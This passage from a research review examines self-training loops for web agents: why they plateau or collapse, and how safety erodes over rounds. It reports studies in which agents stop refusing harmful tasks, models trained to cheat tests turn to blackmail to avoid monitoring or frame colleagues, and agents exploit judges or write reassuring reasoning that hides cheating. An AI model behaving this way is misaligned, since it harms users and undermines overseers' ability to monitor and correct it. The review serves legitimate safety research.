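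Liu and colleagues ran nine rounds of self-play with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles rather than web tasks. On puzzles where the model has to find an input that produces a given output, its average reward as solver rose from 0.15 to 0.94. Epiplexity, a measure of how much there is to learn from the data, was about 49,000 bits in both the first and last rounds, but jumped to 160,000–185,000 bits in four of the rounds in between. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that rising rewards don't mean the loop is producing more to learn.

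The jumps look suspicious, though, because on a second type of puzzle epiplexity was always either about 76,000 bits or about 460,000 to 475,000. The method takes the value from whichever pass through the data gives the shortest overall description, so a small change in the data could switch the pass and change the result abruptly. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that researchers haven't widely validated epiplexity, that some of what it counts may be useless for the task, and that it can't replace accuracy.

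They recommend improving the proposer and judge along with the solver, giving the model more capacity or thinking time as it learns, and having the loop seek out new information suited to its current ability. They didn't test whether these remedies prevent a plateau.

Web agents have an advantage here over a model that writes its own programming puzzles, because websites contain information the model doesn't already have. An agent can still exhaust a fixed set of sites and tasks, which may be what happened to Fang and colleagues' agent. Predicted pages add no outside information, but on Liu and colleagues' account they could still help by turning what the model already knows into a form it can learn to act on, as with the GitHub menu.

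### Five rounds with a skill library

*SCAFFOLD* reports one of the longer runs on web tasks, and its agent was still improving after five rounds. On WebArena, the methods it was compared with levelled off after two or three. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, finished at 42.7%, while SkillRL, the best of the other methods, reached 31.6%.

After each round, the system groups successful attempts at tasks with similar instructions, and GPT-4o turns each group into a short program, such as one that searches a shop and filters the results. New programs can call older ones. The system merges duplicates and removes programs it no longer uses, which kept the library at about 180 programs instead of 470. It then trains the agent's weights on the successful attempts, including the agent's calls to these programs.

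A library can help with tasks that the agent would otherwise never solve, because it reduces the number of decisions the agent must get right. If the agent gets each decision right 90% of the time, it completes 21% of tasks that take 15 decisions and 59% of tasks that take five. The agent with a library called its main model only 5.3 times per completed task, compared with 18.7 times for a standard agent without one.

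Further runs separated the library from the training:

| Version, after five rounds | WebArena |
|---|---|
| Repeated training on its own successes, no library | 30.4% |
| Library, but no weight training | 34.7% |
| Both, but training shows only the individual clicks and not the programs | 38.6% |
| Full system | 42.7% |

Plain self-training did worst, which fits the idea that it runs out of new tasks to succeed at. But the full system had help that a fully self-directed loop wouldn't have, because it used the benchmark's tasks and ground-truth checks instead of a proposer and a judge. It still reached 40.2% with a model as the judge, and 40.8% with a 72-billion-parameter open model writing the programs instead of GPT-4o, so neither the checks nor GPT-4o explains most of its lead. No run used tasks that the system had written for itself.

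## What makes a loop collapse?

A loop collapses when further rounds of training destroy ability the agent already had, whereas an agent on a plateau keeps what it has learned. This happened to WebRL's agent when it trained without its replay buffer. The controlled evidence on why loops collapse comes from code, mathematics and language games, not from websites. In those settings, a program can often check thousands of answers with little compute, so researchers can rerun the same loop with one part changed.

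### Two loops without human tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to write programming puzzles and solve them. A puzzle consists of a Python program, an input and an output. The model writes the program and the input, and Python runs them to get the output, so the right answer doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The same model then has to work out one of the three parts from the other two.

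A puzzle enters training only if its program runs without an error, avoids a list of risky system packages and gives the same output twice. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Training with this loop raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on code and maths tests from 40.2% to 50.4%.

*R-Zero* does without Python. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started from two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trained them separately on maths questions that the proposer invents. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns

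1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble each other. Questions with three to seven matching answers enter training, where the solver earns 1 for giving the labelled answer. This is an agreement reward, because it depends on what the model's other attempts say and not on the truth.

Huang and colleagues had stronger models check samples of the labels. They also tried a version in which one model plays both roles:

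| Round | Labels correct (GPT-4o's check) | Labels correct (Gemini's check) | Maths score | Labels correct, one shared model | Maths score, one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.6, so the two-model version lost about 40% of its gain in the fourth round. The shared model was already declining in the second round.

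The proposer's reward helps explain why the labels get worse. It is highest when only half of the solver's answers agree, and agreement that low is weak evidence that the majority answer is right. The questions also became harder. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's questions right and 47% of the third round's. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar fall, from 72% to 61% over three rounds, in VisPlay, a loop that writes questions about images. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), by contrast, the model labelled a fixed pool of questions, and its labels became more accurate from round to round. That suggests the labels get worse because the questions keep getting harder, although the methods differ in other ways too.

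Wrong labels probably explain only part of the collapse. Huang and colleagues' smallest model started to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the third round, when 49% were correct. They suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes its answers less varied and amplifies its biases.

### Changing the rewards and the filter separately

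*R-Zero* differs from *Absolute Zero* in several ways, so comparing them can't show which part keeps a loop stable. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the parts one at a time. They used GRPO, with 16 answers per program, to train one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to write Python programs and predict what the programs print.

In some runs the solver earned a reward of 1 for giving the true output. In others it earned the share of the 16 answers that matched its own, so an answer given by four attempts earned 4/16. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. The task filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any response in a readable format could enter training.

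Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language they made up, with 15 operators on whole numbers. Every valid expression in it has exactly one answer, and the model had no earlier experience with it. These are the results for the seven combinations they ran:

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Task filter | Python accuracy | Tiny-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
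| *Before training* | | | about 14% | about 53% |
| True outputs | True outputs | On | 71% | 61% |
| True outputs | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own claims | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Its own claims | True outputs | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Its own claims | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the filter determined whether the solver collapsed, regardless of the reward. A solver that never received a true answer still reached 67% with the filter, while one trained with true rewards fell below 1% without it. The runs without the filter also collapsed on two related tests, predicting a program's input and writing code.

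In the tiny language, solvers with agreement rewards still lost ability without the filter, but solvers with true rewards stayed close to where they started. With only 150 test problems, differences of a few points around 53% could be chance, but the falls to 38% and 18% are much too large for that.

### How answers converge on a shared error

Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer A to some question 40% of the time, the correct answer B 30% of the time, and three other answers 10% of the time each. Under an agreement reward, an answer earns on average roughly its own probability. The average reward over all attempts is then

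0.4² + 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.28

A earns 0.12 more than average, B 0.02 more, and the others 0.18 less. Training at first makes both A and B more likely. But once A reaches 50%, B 32% and the others 6% each, the average reward is 0.36. B, the correct answer, now earns less than average, so training starts to make it less likely. In the end all 16 attempts give answer A and earn the full reward. Every advantage is then zero, so the training signal can't lead the model back.

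If B had started with 40% and A with 30%, the same process would have ended on the correct answer. Agreement rewards can therefore improve a model that gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes a simplified model of training on a single problem. It proves that if training does too little to encourage varied answers, the policy almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start.

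Experiments on language models fit this account. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers. Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing of the fall depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

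In Pu and colleagues' unfiltered Python runs, the average agreement reward exceeded the true accuracy by nearly 100 percentage points within about 200 steps, which means that almost all the answers agreed with each other but were wrong. A solver that answered "0" to every program would get the same result.

With the filter on, the gap stayed near zero. A plausible reason is that 16 separate attempts at a clean program can reliably agree by working out the correct output, while attempts at a program with no single right output are more likely to agree by following a shared habit. Bad tasks can therefore earn higher agreement rewards than good ones, so the reward doesn't reduce their influence on training.

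### How ambiguous tasks spoil true rewards

A solver with true rewards gains nothing from agreement itself, so its collapse needs another explanation. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering inside Python, on how decimal numbers are displayed, or on side effects. For example, a program might print three names in an order that changes from run to run. The recorded output shows only one of the six possible orders, so a solver that predicts another order gets 0 even though its answer is just as good. On the next such program, its prediction may match by chance. The reward is "true" because it comes from running the program, but it measures almost no skill.

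The proposer was rewarded for writing such programs. Pu and colleagues set its reward highest when the solver fails, and an unpredictable program very reliably makes the solver fail. No such programs exist in the tiny language, which explains why true rewards were enough there.

This account explains why the solver stopped learning, but it explains less well why its accuracy fell from 14% to 0.2%. A purely random reward should leave a model roughly unchanged or make it drift slowly. The damage may have come through the proposer, because a single model played both roles and every update to the proposer also changed the solver. The faster decline of Huang and colleagues' shared model fits this explanation, but neither experiment tests it directly.

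### Did a proposer that knew the truth make things worse?

Two of the unfiltered Python runs rewarded the solver for agreement and differed only in the proposer's reward. The solver collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims, though both solvers ended below 1%. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. They argue that a proposer with access to true outputs concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, and that 16 answers converge on a shared error fastest when the tasks are clean.

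The speed difference may be real, but the explanation fits poorly with the filtered runs. In those runs, the solver practised almost entirely on clean programs, with the same agreement reward and the same kind of proposer, and reached 67%. In the tiny language, the solver whose proposer used true outputs also kept more of its ability, 38% against 18%. It seems safer to conclude that better information for the proposer doesn't protect a solver that learns only from agreement.

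### Letting some bad tasks through

Real filters make mistakes. Even the rule that a program must give the same output twice will pass half of the programs that choose between two outputs at random. Pu and colleagues therefore measured how much leakage the loop could tolerate by letting each task that failed the check into training with probability ε. They rewarded the solver for agreement and the proposer according to its own claims.

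With no leakage, the agreement reward in training exceeded true accuracy by 16 percentage points. At 5% leakage, the gap grew to 44 points, but accuracy on new output-prediction problems fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. That accuracy was still 65.1% at 20% leakage, but it was 0.4% at 40%.

This collapse was easy to miss in a broader test score that also covered easier and less closely related problems. At 40% leakage the model scored 32.9%, slightly above the 31.3% it had scored before training, so a developer comparing only those two scores would have noticed no harm. But the model scored 61.9% when trained without leakage, so nearly all the gain was gone. The score fell below its starting level only at 70% leakage.

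These percentages are shares of the invalid tasks, not of the training data. If a share v of the proposer's tasks is invalid, the invalid share of what enters training is

vε / (vε + 1 − v)

With ε at 5%, about 5% of admitted tasks are invalid when half the proposals are invalid, but 31% are when nine in ten proposals are. The same filter therefore lets in far more bad data if the proposer drifts towards invalid tasks. Pu and colleagues give a similar reason why their loop broke down sooner than work on fixed tasks would predict. In their account, admitted bad tasks change the proposer, which then writes more of them. In one study they cite, training on a fixed set of tasks still produced most of the normal gain when up to 15% of the checker's labels were wrong.

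The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400, but at step 450 it was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strict run. Oddly, leakage did more harm when it began late than when it was there from the start. This may be due to chance differences between runs, since the paper does not report how much results varied across repeated runs.

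A strict filter can also leave few tasks to train on. Late in the run without leakage, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered training, and progress stopped after about 440 steps. Leakage didn't help with this plateau. It let in more bad tasks, but the number of useful ones did not grow.

### Collapse in language games

*Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a collapse in which every task is valid and every reward is correct. One model plays both sides of games such as Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that they value differently. The rules decide who wins, so the reward doesn't depend on a judge the model could fool or on labels that could be wrong.

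During ordinary self-play on Negotiation, the training reward and the length of the games rose, as if the model were learning. Its win rate against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0, fell. The researchers trace this to a loss of variety in the outcomes, which they measure with match entropy:

H = −(1/log 3) Σ p log p

The sum runs over the shares p of wins, draws and losses. H is 1 when each makes up a third of the games and 0 when every game ends the same way. If 98% of games are draws and the rest are split evenly between wins and losses, H is about 0.1. When nearly all games end the same way, nearly all advantages are close to zero.

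This resembles the last stage of agreement training, in which 16 identical answers also leave nothing to learn from. But the game-playing model's strategies converge because it plays only against itself, and a strategy that works against a copy may fail against other opponents. The vanishing signal better explains why the model stops improving than why it gets worse. Its win rate fell earlier, probably because it adapted to that one opponent.

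Wang and colleagues' remedy detects when outcomes are both uniform and no longer changing, then raises the advantage of rare outcomes and lowers that of common ones. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it reached an average win rate of 32.4% on Negotiation, compared with 20.7% for the next-best method. It also came first in the other two games.

### Early warning signs

The gap between the training reward and true accuracy on the same tasks is a better warning sign than the reward alone, which rose during the collapse in Negotiation and reached its maximum when Pu and colleagues' solvers agreed on wrong answers. The gap widened at 5% leakage, well before accuracy fell. Measuring it requires true answers for only a sample of the training tasks. Huang and colleagues detected the fall in label accuracy by checking 200 questions per round with GPT-4o.

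A separate test should stay close to what the agent practises, because a broad average can hide a complete loss of the practised skill. Match entropy in games, the variety of answers to one question, and the form of the proposed tasks can also reveal a collapse, and none of them requires knowing the true answers. Liu and colleagues reran an *Absolute Zero* loop and found that the solver got worse while the proposer's puzzles became repetitive. They also note reports of trivial puzzles in which the program returns its input. These puzzles are valid, so a filter that checks only whether programs run would admit them.

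He et al. propose testing a model before the main training by training it on agreement or confidence rewards and recording how many steps it takes to collapse. Models that last longer tend to gain more from reinforcement learning with true rewards. This step count helps in choosing a model, but the loop itself still needs monitoring.

### The case for better rewards

Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters training matters more than how the loop scores it. Much other work treats collapse as a problem of reward design. The best evidence for that view comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Their loop proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. For each theorem the solver can't yet prove, a proposer writes a simpler, related one.

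When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, its theorems grew long and convoluted, and more than 80% ended up with conclusions of the form "this or that or that". Bailey and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a quality score from a third copy of the model, which rated how relevant and how cleanly stated each theorem was. The theorems stayed natural, and the solver kept improving for 200 rounds. By then this 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

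Other work changes the rewards in different ways. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree, and *J-Zero* (2026) also trains the judge inside the loop. Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers to an agreement reward on maths problems. The bonus prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the model's samples, but the model's first answer was right less often. They also prove that an incentive that treats all answers alike can't overturn a wrong majority and can only keep the correct answer available for something else to select.

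The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lean's checker leaves no doubt about whether a proof is valid, so Bailey and colleagues' solver had reliable rewards, much like the solvers with true rewards in the tiny language. The remaining problem was useless tasks, which a better reward solved. Their quality score also relied on human work, because the researchers read generated theorems, identified flaws and adjusted the scoring instructions.

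A filter and a reward can also have the same effect. If every attempt at an invalid task earned 0, the solver would learn nothing from that task under GRPO, exactly as if a filter had removed it. Both methods require information about which tasks are valid. Pu and colleagues' filter got this information by running the programs, so even the runs with pure agreement rewards used some ground truth. None of the proposer rewards they define includes a penalty for invalid programs, whereas Zhao and colleagues give such proposals a negative reward. The experiments therefore show that the filter was enough in these runs and that four combinations of rewards weren't, but they don't rule out that another reward could be.

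### What probably carries over to the web

The evidence closest to web browsing comes from *SCOPE* (2026), in which a proposer searches through documents and writes open-ended tasks about them. A fixed copy of the original model checks the quality of each task. Without these checks, the proposer drifted to generic tasks that were unrelated to the source document but still earned reward. This suggests that filtering can matter outside code, and that a model can do it when a program can't.

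The rest is inference. Websites resemble Python more than the tiny language, since many web tasks, including most of WebVoyager's, have several defensible answers or answers that change over time. If the task is to find a good family hotel in Lisbon, a careful judge may pass one reasonable choice and fail another. If so, better judging would not be enough. Removing such tasks, or rewording them until the check accepts every right answer, should make the loop more stable.

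Most web loops don't train the proposer, which gives them some protection that Pu and colleagues' loop lacked. WebRL's proposer, GPT-4o, can't learn to earn reward by writing ambiguous tasks. But WebRL bases new tasks on those the agent has failed, so without its filters, impossible tasks could still accumulate among the examples.

The agent and judge seem most likely to converge on the same error when one model plays both roles, as in Fang and colleagues' loop. An agent learning to exploit a separate judge is a different failure, but the training reward would look equally good in both cases.

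Rebuilt websites with databases would allow a direct test of whether reward design or task filtering keeps a loop stable. The proposer would have to be trained, as in Pu and colleagues' loop. A filter could run each task's database query after two resets of the site and keep the task only if the answers match. The experiment would compare four versions of the loop, with the filter on or off and the proposer rewarded for difficulty alone or for both difficulty and quality. Each version would need several runs of a few hundred steps, with a model as the judge during training and database checks on separate tasks to measure real ability. If the quality reward kept the unfiltered loop stable, reward design would be the main way to prevent collapse on the web too. If only the filtered versions stayed stable, developers would do better to focus on choosing which tasks to admit.

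## Does safe behaviour survive repeated self-training?

Self-training can change what an agent is willing to do even when training doesn't collapse. The reward measures whether the agent finished its task, but not whether it should have refused or whether it was careful with other people's data. The agent could therefore stop refusing tasks it should refuse and become careless with data while its success rate rises.

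Very little of the evidence comes from web agents, and none of the studies below tested one over several rounds of tasks set by a model. The closest studies looked at a desktop agent trained on its own curriculum, web agents trained once on existing data, and web agents that changed only their notes. The rest of the evidence comes from code and text.

### Safety scores before and after

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define misevolution as self-improvement that leads an agent into unintended harmful behaviour. They ran safety tests on models from three self-training systems before and after training.

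SEAgent, which operates a computer, is the most similar to a web agent. Another model writes its practice tasks, which get harder as SEAgent improves. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. Some cases contain a harmful instruction from the user, and others contain a hazard such as a phishing site. After self-training, the rate at which the agent completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing sites it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, and on other web tasks from 54.5% to 68.2%. The trained agent carried out harmful or biased instructions that the original agent had explicitly refused.

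The rate rose in eight of the ten kinds of case, but the figures are uncertain. Each kind had only about 14 cases, and the percentages imply that the number of cases scored differed between the two tests. The overall figure before training is the simple average of the ten rates, but the same average after training is 53.3%, two points lower than the published total.

The other detailed results concern *Absolute Zero*, whose models practise on Python puzzles and never use a browser:

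| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests (HarmBench) | Refusals to write malicious code (RedCode-Gen) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | not tested |
| 14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | not tested |
| 7B coding | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coding | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The 7B coding model refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious code before training and one afterwards. When Shao and colleagues reran the training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. The safety score also fell for the third system, AgentGen, which trains a 70-billion-parameter model on planning tasks in generated environments. The base models probably had little training in refusal, so their results are weaker evidence about models with thorough safety training.

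### Less willing to refuse, or better at the task?

An agent that gets better at using software will complete more harmful tasks even if its willingness stays the same. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks in the code editor VS Code rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, for example. If ρ is the share of harmful tasks that an agent refuses and c is the share of the remaining tasks that it completes, then

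share of harmful tasks completed = (1 − ρ)c

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, measured both refusals and completions on the web. They fine-tuned three small models on WebRL's web navigation data, then gave them 63 harmful tasks from WebDojo, a benchmark they built themselves:

| Model | Success on WebArena-Lite | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
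|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 15 → 39 | 20 → 5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 17 → 34 | 2 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 9 → 36 | 2 → 8 |

All three agents completed far more harmful tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, Llama completed 35% before training and 67% afterwards. If it had kept refusing as often as before, the share of all harmful tasks it completed would have risen from 24% to 46%, instead of to 62%. Better browsing therefore accounts for more than half of the increase. GLM and Qwen refused almost nothing even before training, so their poor browsing had been the main limit on the harm they could do.

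The split for Llama is uncertain, because the fine-tuned agent refused none of the harmful tasks in a later experiment in the same paper. Hahm and colleagues also trained by imitation, without repeated rounds. Their Llama agent did about as well on ordinary tasks as WebRL's agent did after imitation, so the results may apply to an agent about to start self-training. They don't show what effect eight rounds of self-training would have.

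### Practice that never calls for a refusal

Practice tasks are nearly always harmless, so the agent never earns a reward for refusing. If it refuses one, the judge normally marks the attempt as a failure. GRPO then makes refusal less likely whenever other attempts at the same task succeed, and rejection fine-tuning leaves the refusal out of the training data. Patel and colleagues' filter, for instance, discarded every attempt in which the agent gave up.

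WebRL's KL constraint probably offers limited protection for safe behaviour. Harmful requests don't come up during practice, so the agent's response to them could change considerably without increasing the penalty.

Hahm and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning suppresses a model's habit of refusing without erasing it. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model was much more likely to start its response by carrying out the task. But its internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and when the researchers artificially strengthened that signal, the refusal rate rose from zero to 95.9%.

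The training method may also affect safety. Shao and colleagues collected the correct puzzle solutions from an *Absolute Zero* run and trained the original 7B coding model to imitate them. They found nothing harmful in this data, yet the model's HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. This is worrying for web agents because PAE and several other systems also train an agent to imitate its own successes. But the result comes from one model, and the two methods may have changed the weights by different amounts.

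Experience from harmless tasks can also make an agent less safe, even when its weights stay fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models collect notes from ordinary WebArena tasks and then tested the models on harmful browser tasks. All seven completed more of the harmful tasks with the notes than without them. GPT-4o's completion rate rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

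The content of the notes, rather than the length of the prompt, seems to cause the change. When the agent kept adding notes as it worked, GPT-4o reached 51%, but replacing the notes with equally long instructions brought it back to 38%. The notes explain how to get things done and contain nothing about when to stop.

A model can lose the habit of refusing even while training on its own refusals, so the lack of refusals in practice can't be the whole explanation. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied this with text models in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. In their method, a model predicts its answer with an extra cue in the prompt, then learns to make the same predictions without the cue. The updated model supplies the predictions for the next round.

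One experiment used 20 harmful requests that the model at first refused or answered safely, with the word "Excellent" as the cue. After repeated rounds, Qwen3-14B complied with 97% of a separate set of harmful requests, up from 31%. Feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals also made the model less safe.

Harmless prompts had this effect when the researchers selected them with the help of an already misaligned model, but not when they were randomly generated, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary practice tasks. The figures come from the point in training where the model scored worst on safety, and the method does not reward completing tasks, so it is unclear how much of this applies to web agents that train on their own tasks.

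### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

An agent can also become less safe by learning to exploit its reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran.

The researchers then tested the model in situations unrelated to coding. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules so that the firm would expand its AI trading programme. Misconduct increased as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

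A web loop can create the same conditions by accident. If an impossible task gets past the task filter, the agent can earn a reward only by fooling the judge. Filtering out such tasks may help prevent the agent from learning to cheat, as well as protect its browsing skills. But these experiments don't show whether a web agent that learns to fool its judge would also misbehave elsewhere, and the hints made cheating easier to discover than it might be in ordinary training.

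Jose and Stastny largely prevented the spread by changing the training prompt to describe cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated, but its misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. This method, called inoculation prompting, may not always work, since they cite a replication on other models that found no measurable benefit.

They also tried to teach the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The resulting model described cheating favourably, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

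### Training data and private information

Training on model-written data can also make a model less safe, even after the data is screened. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on synthetic tool-use records raised how often it leaked information in a test scenario from 4.6% to about 24%, and that filtering the records barely reduced the leaking.

There is even less evidence about care with personal data than about refusals. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The program left in ages and postcodes, which could help someone identify the patients. The example was made by hand, and the agent saved tools without changing its weights. It still suggests testing whether web agents expose personal details that a task doesn't require, even when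 they complete the task correctly.

### Testing between rounds

The most direct precaution is to test safety after every round and keep earlier versions of the agent in case one needs to be restored. Shao and colleagues recommend both for agents that modify themselves. The tests should count refusals separately from completed harmful tasks, because the Llama and Qwen results above call for different responses. They should also include harmless requests, to detect whether the agent has started refusing too much.

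Small test sets will miss a gradual decline. With 63 tasks and a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error is about six points, so a five-point drop in one round would be hard to distinguish from chance. Each new version needs comparing with the original agent as well as the previous one, because a rule that allows a three-point drop per round would allow a 24-point drop over eight rounds.

Even large test sets cover only the failures that someone thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

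### Restoring or practising refusals

If a test shows a decline, developers can give the agent more safety training. Shao and colleagues did this with the 7B base model from *Absolute Zero* and raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, which recovered most of the loss. Another round of self-training could undo this. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that current alignment methods based on reinforcement learning gave agents only limited protection against this kind of drift. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers could reduce alignment failures through further training, but it did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

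Adding harmful tasks to training, and rewarding the agent for refusing them, would give it the practice at refusing that it lacks. The judge would have to recognise when the agent should refuse, and training would need enough harmless tasks to keep the agent from refusing everything. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar by adding records of refusals to the agent's notes. Harmful behaviour rose less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which uses self-play to train for safety, also describes balancing safety and usefulness as an unsolved problem.

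Hahm and colleagues tested a way to make web agents refuse harmful tasks without retraining them. When they made every response from the Llama agent begin with "I can't", it refused all the harmful tasks, but its success rate on WebArena-Lite fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had a model propose other openings and kept the one that best combined refusals with success on harmless tasks. Across the three web agents, the chosen openings raised the refusal rate on harmful tasks by an average of 68 percentage points and lowered the success rate on harmless ones by only 1.8. An opening chosen for one version of an agent may work less well after further training, so a self-training loop would have to keep checking it.

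### Monitoring the training run

Developers can monitor what the agent does during practice as well as test it afterwards. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models. In a web loop, a monitor could look for invented results, attempts to get around a login page, or visits to private records that the task didn't require. It could also catch an agent exploiting its judge before many rounds of training had reinforced the behaviour.

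A monitor is less likely to notice that the agent has stopped refusing harmful requests, because practice seldom includes such requests. The monitor may also rely on the agent's written reasoning to detect misconduct. If the judge rewards reasoning that looks honest, the agent may learn to write reassuring explanations while it continues to cheat. It is safer to show the reasoning to the monitor but not to the judge. *ZeroGUI* withheld its agent's comments from the judge to improve accuracy.

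## How much of the reported improvement is real?

Small test sets blur success rates as well as refusal rates. WebRL's 8B agent completed 70 of WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, or 42.4%. If those tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.424 × 0.576/165) ≈ 0.038

The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.5 points either way, so the agent's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 35% to 50%.

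A comparison between two agents contains two such errors, so the gap between their scores has to be about √2 times the margin before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The table gives the margin and the required gap for several tests. The last four scores come from the agents of Yang and colleagues and of *WebGym*. DeepShop is a set of online shopping tasks.

| Test | Tasks | Score | 95% margin | Gap needed between two agents near that score |
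|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | 165 | 42.4% | ±7.5 points | 10.7 points |
| DeepShop | 150 | 64.0% | ±7.7 | 10.9 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 67.0% | ±5.3 | 7.5 |
| WebVoyager, 595-task edition | 595 | 74.1% | ±3.5 | 5.0 |
| WebGym's test set | 1,167 | 42.9% | ±2.8 | 4.0 |

WebRL's rise from 20.6% to 42.4% is about twice the difference needed to make chance an unlikely explanation. Its twelve-point lead over DigiRL is just above that threshold, and the eight to ten points that Qi and colleagues gained from new tasks are slightly below it. Differences of two or three points, such as those between versions of the proposer's prompt, could easily be chance. Scores for single sites are even less certain. A score of 50% on 30 tasks has a margin of error of 18 points either way.

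This calculation is somewhat too strict when both agents attempt the same tasks, because only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose one agent solves 20 tasks that the other fails, and fails 6 that the other solves. Its lead is 8.5 points with a margin of error of about 6, so the lead is probably real. If the counts are 45 and 31, the lead is the same but the margin of error is about 10. Readers can check this only if researchers publish the results for each task.

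### Older tests, lenient judges and changing sites

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues then had people score six agents on Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four completed 28 to 31%. Those four included SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, and the three newer agents did no better than it did.

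Xue and colleagues conclude that the older benchmark overstated what web agents could do. They blame its narrow range of sites, its many shortcuts and a judge that marked false answers as correct. Some of the drop in scores on Online-Mind2Web must also come from its harder tasks and from their instruction to agents not to use Google Search.

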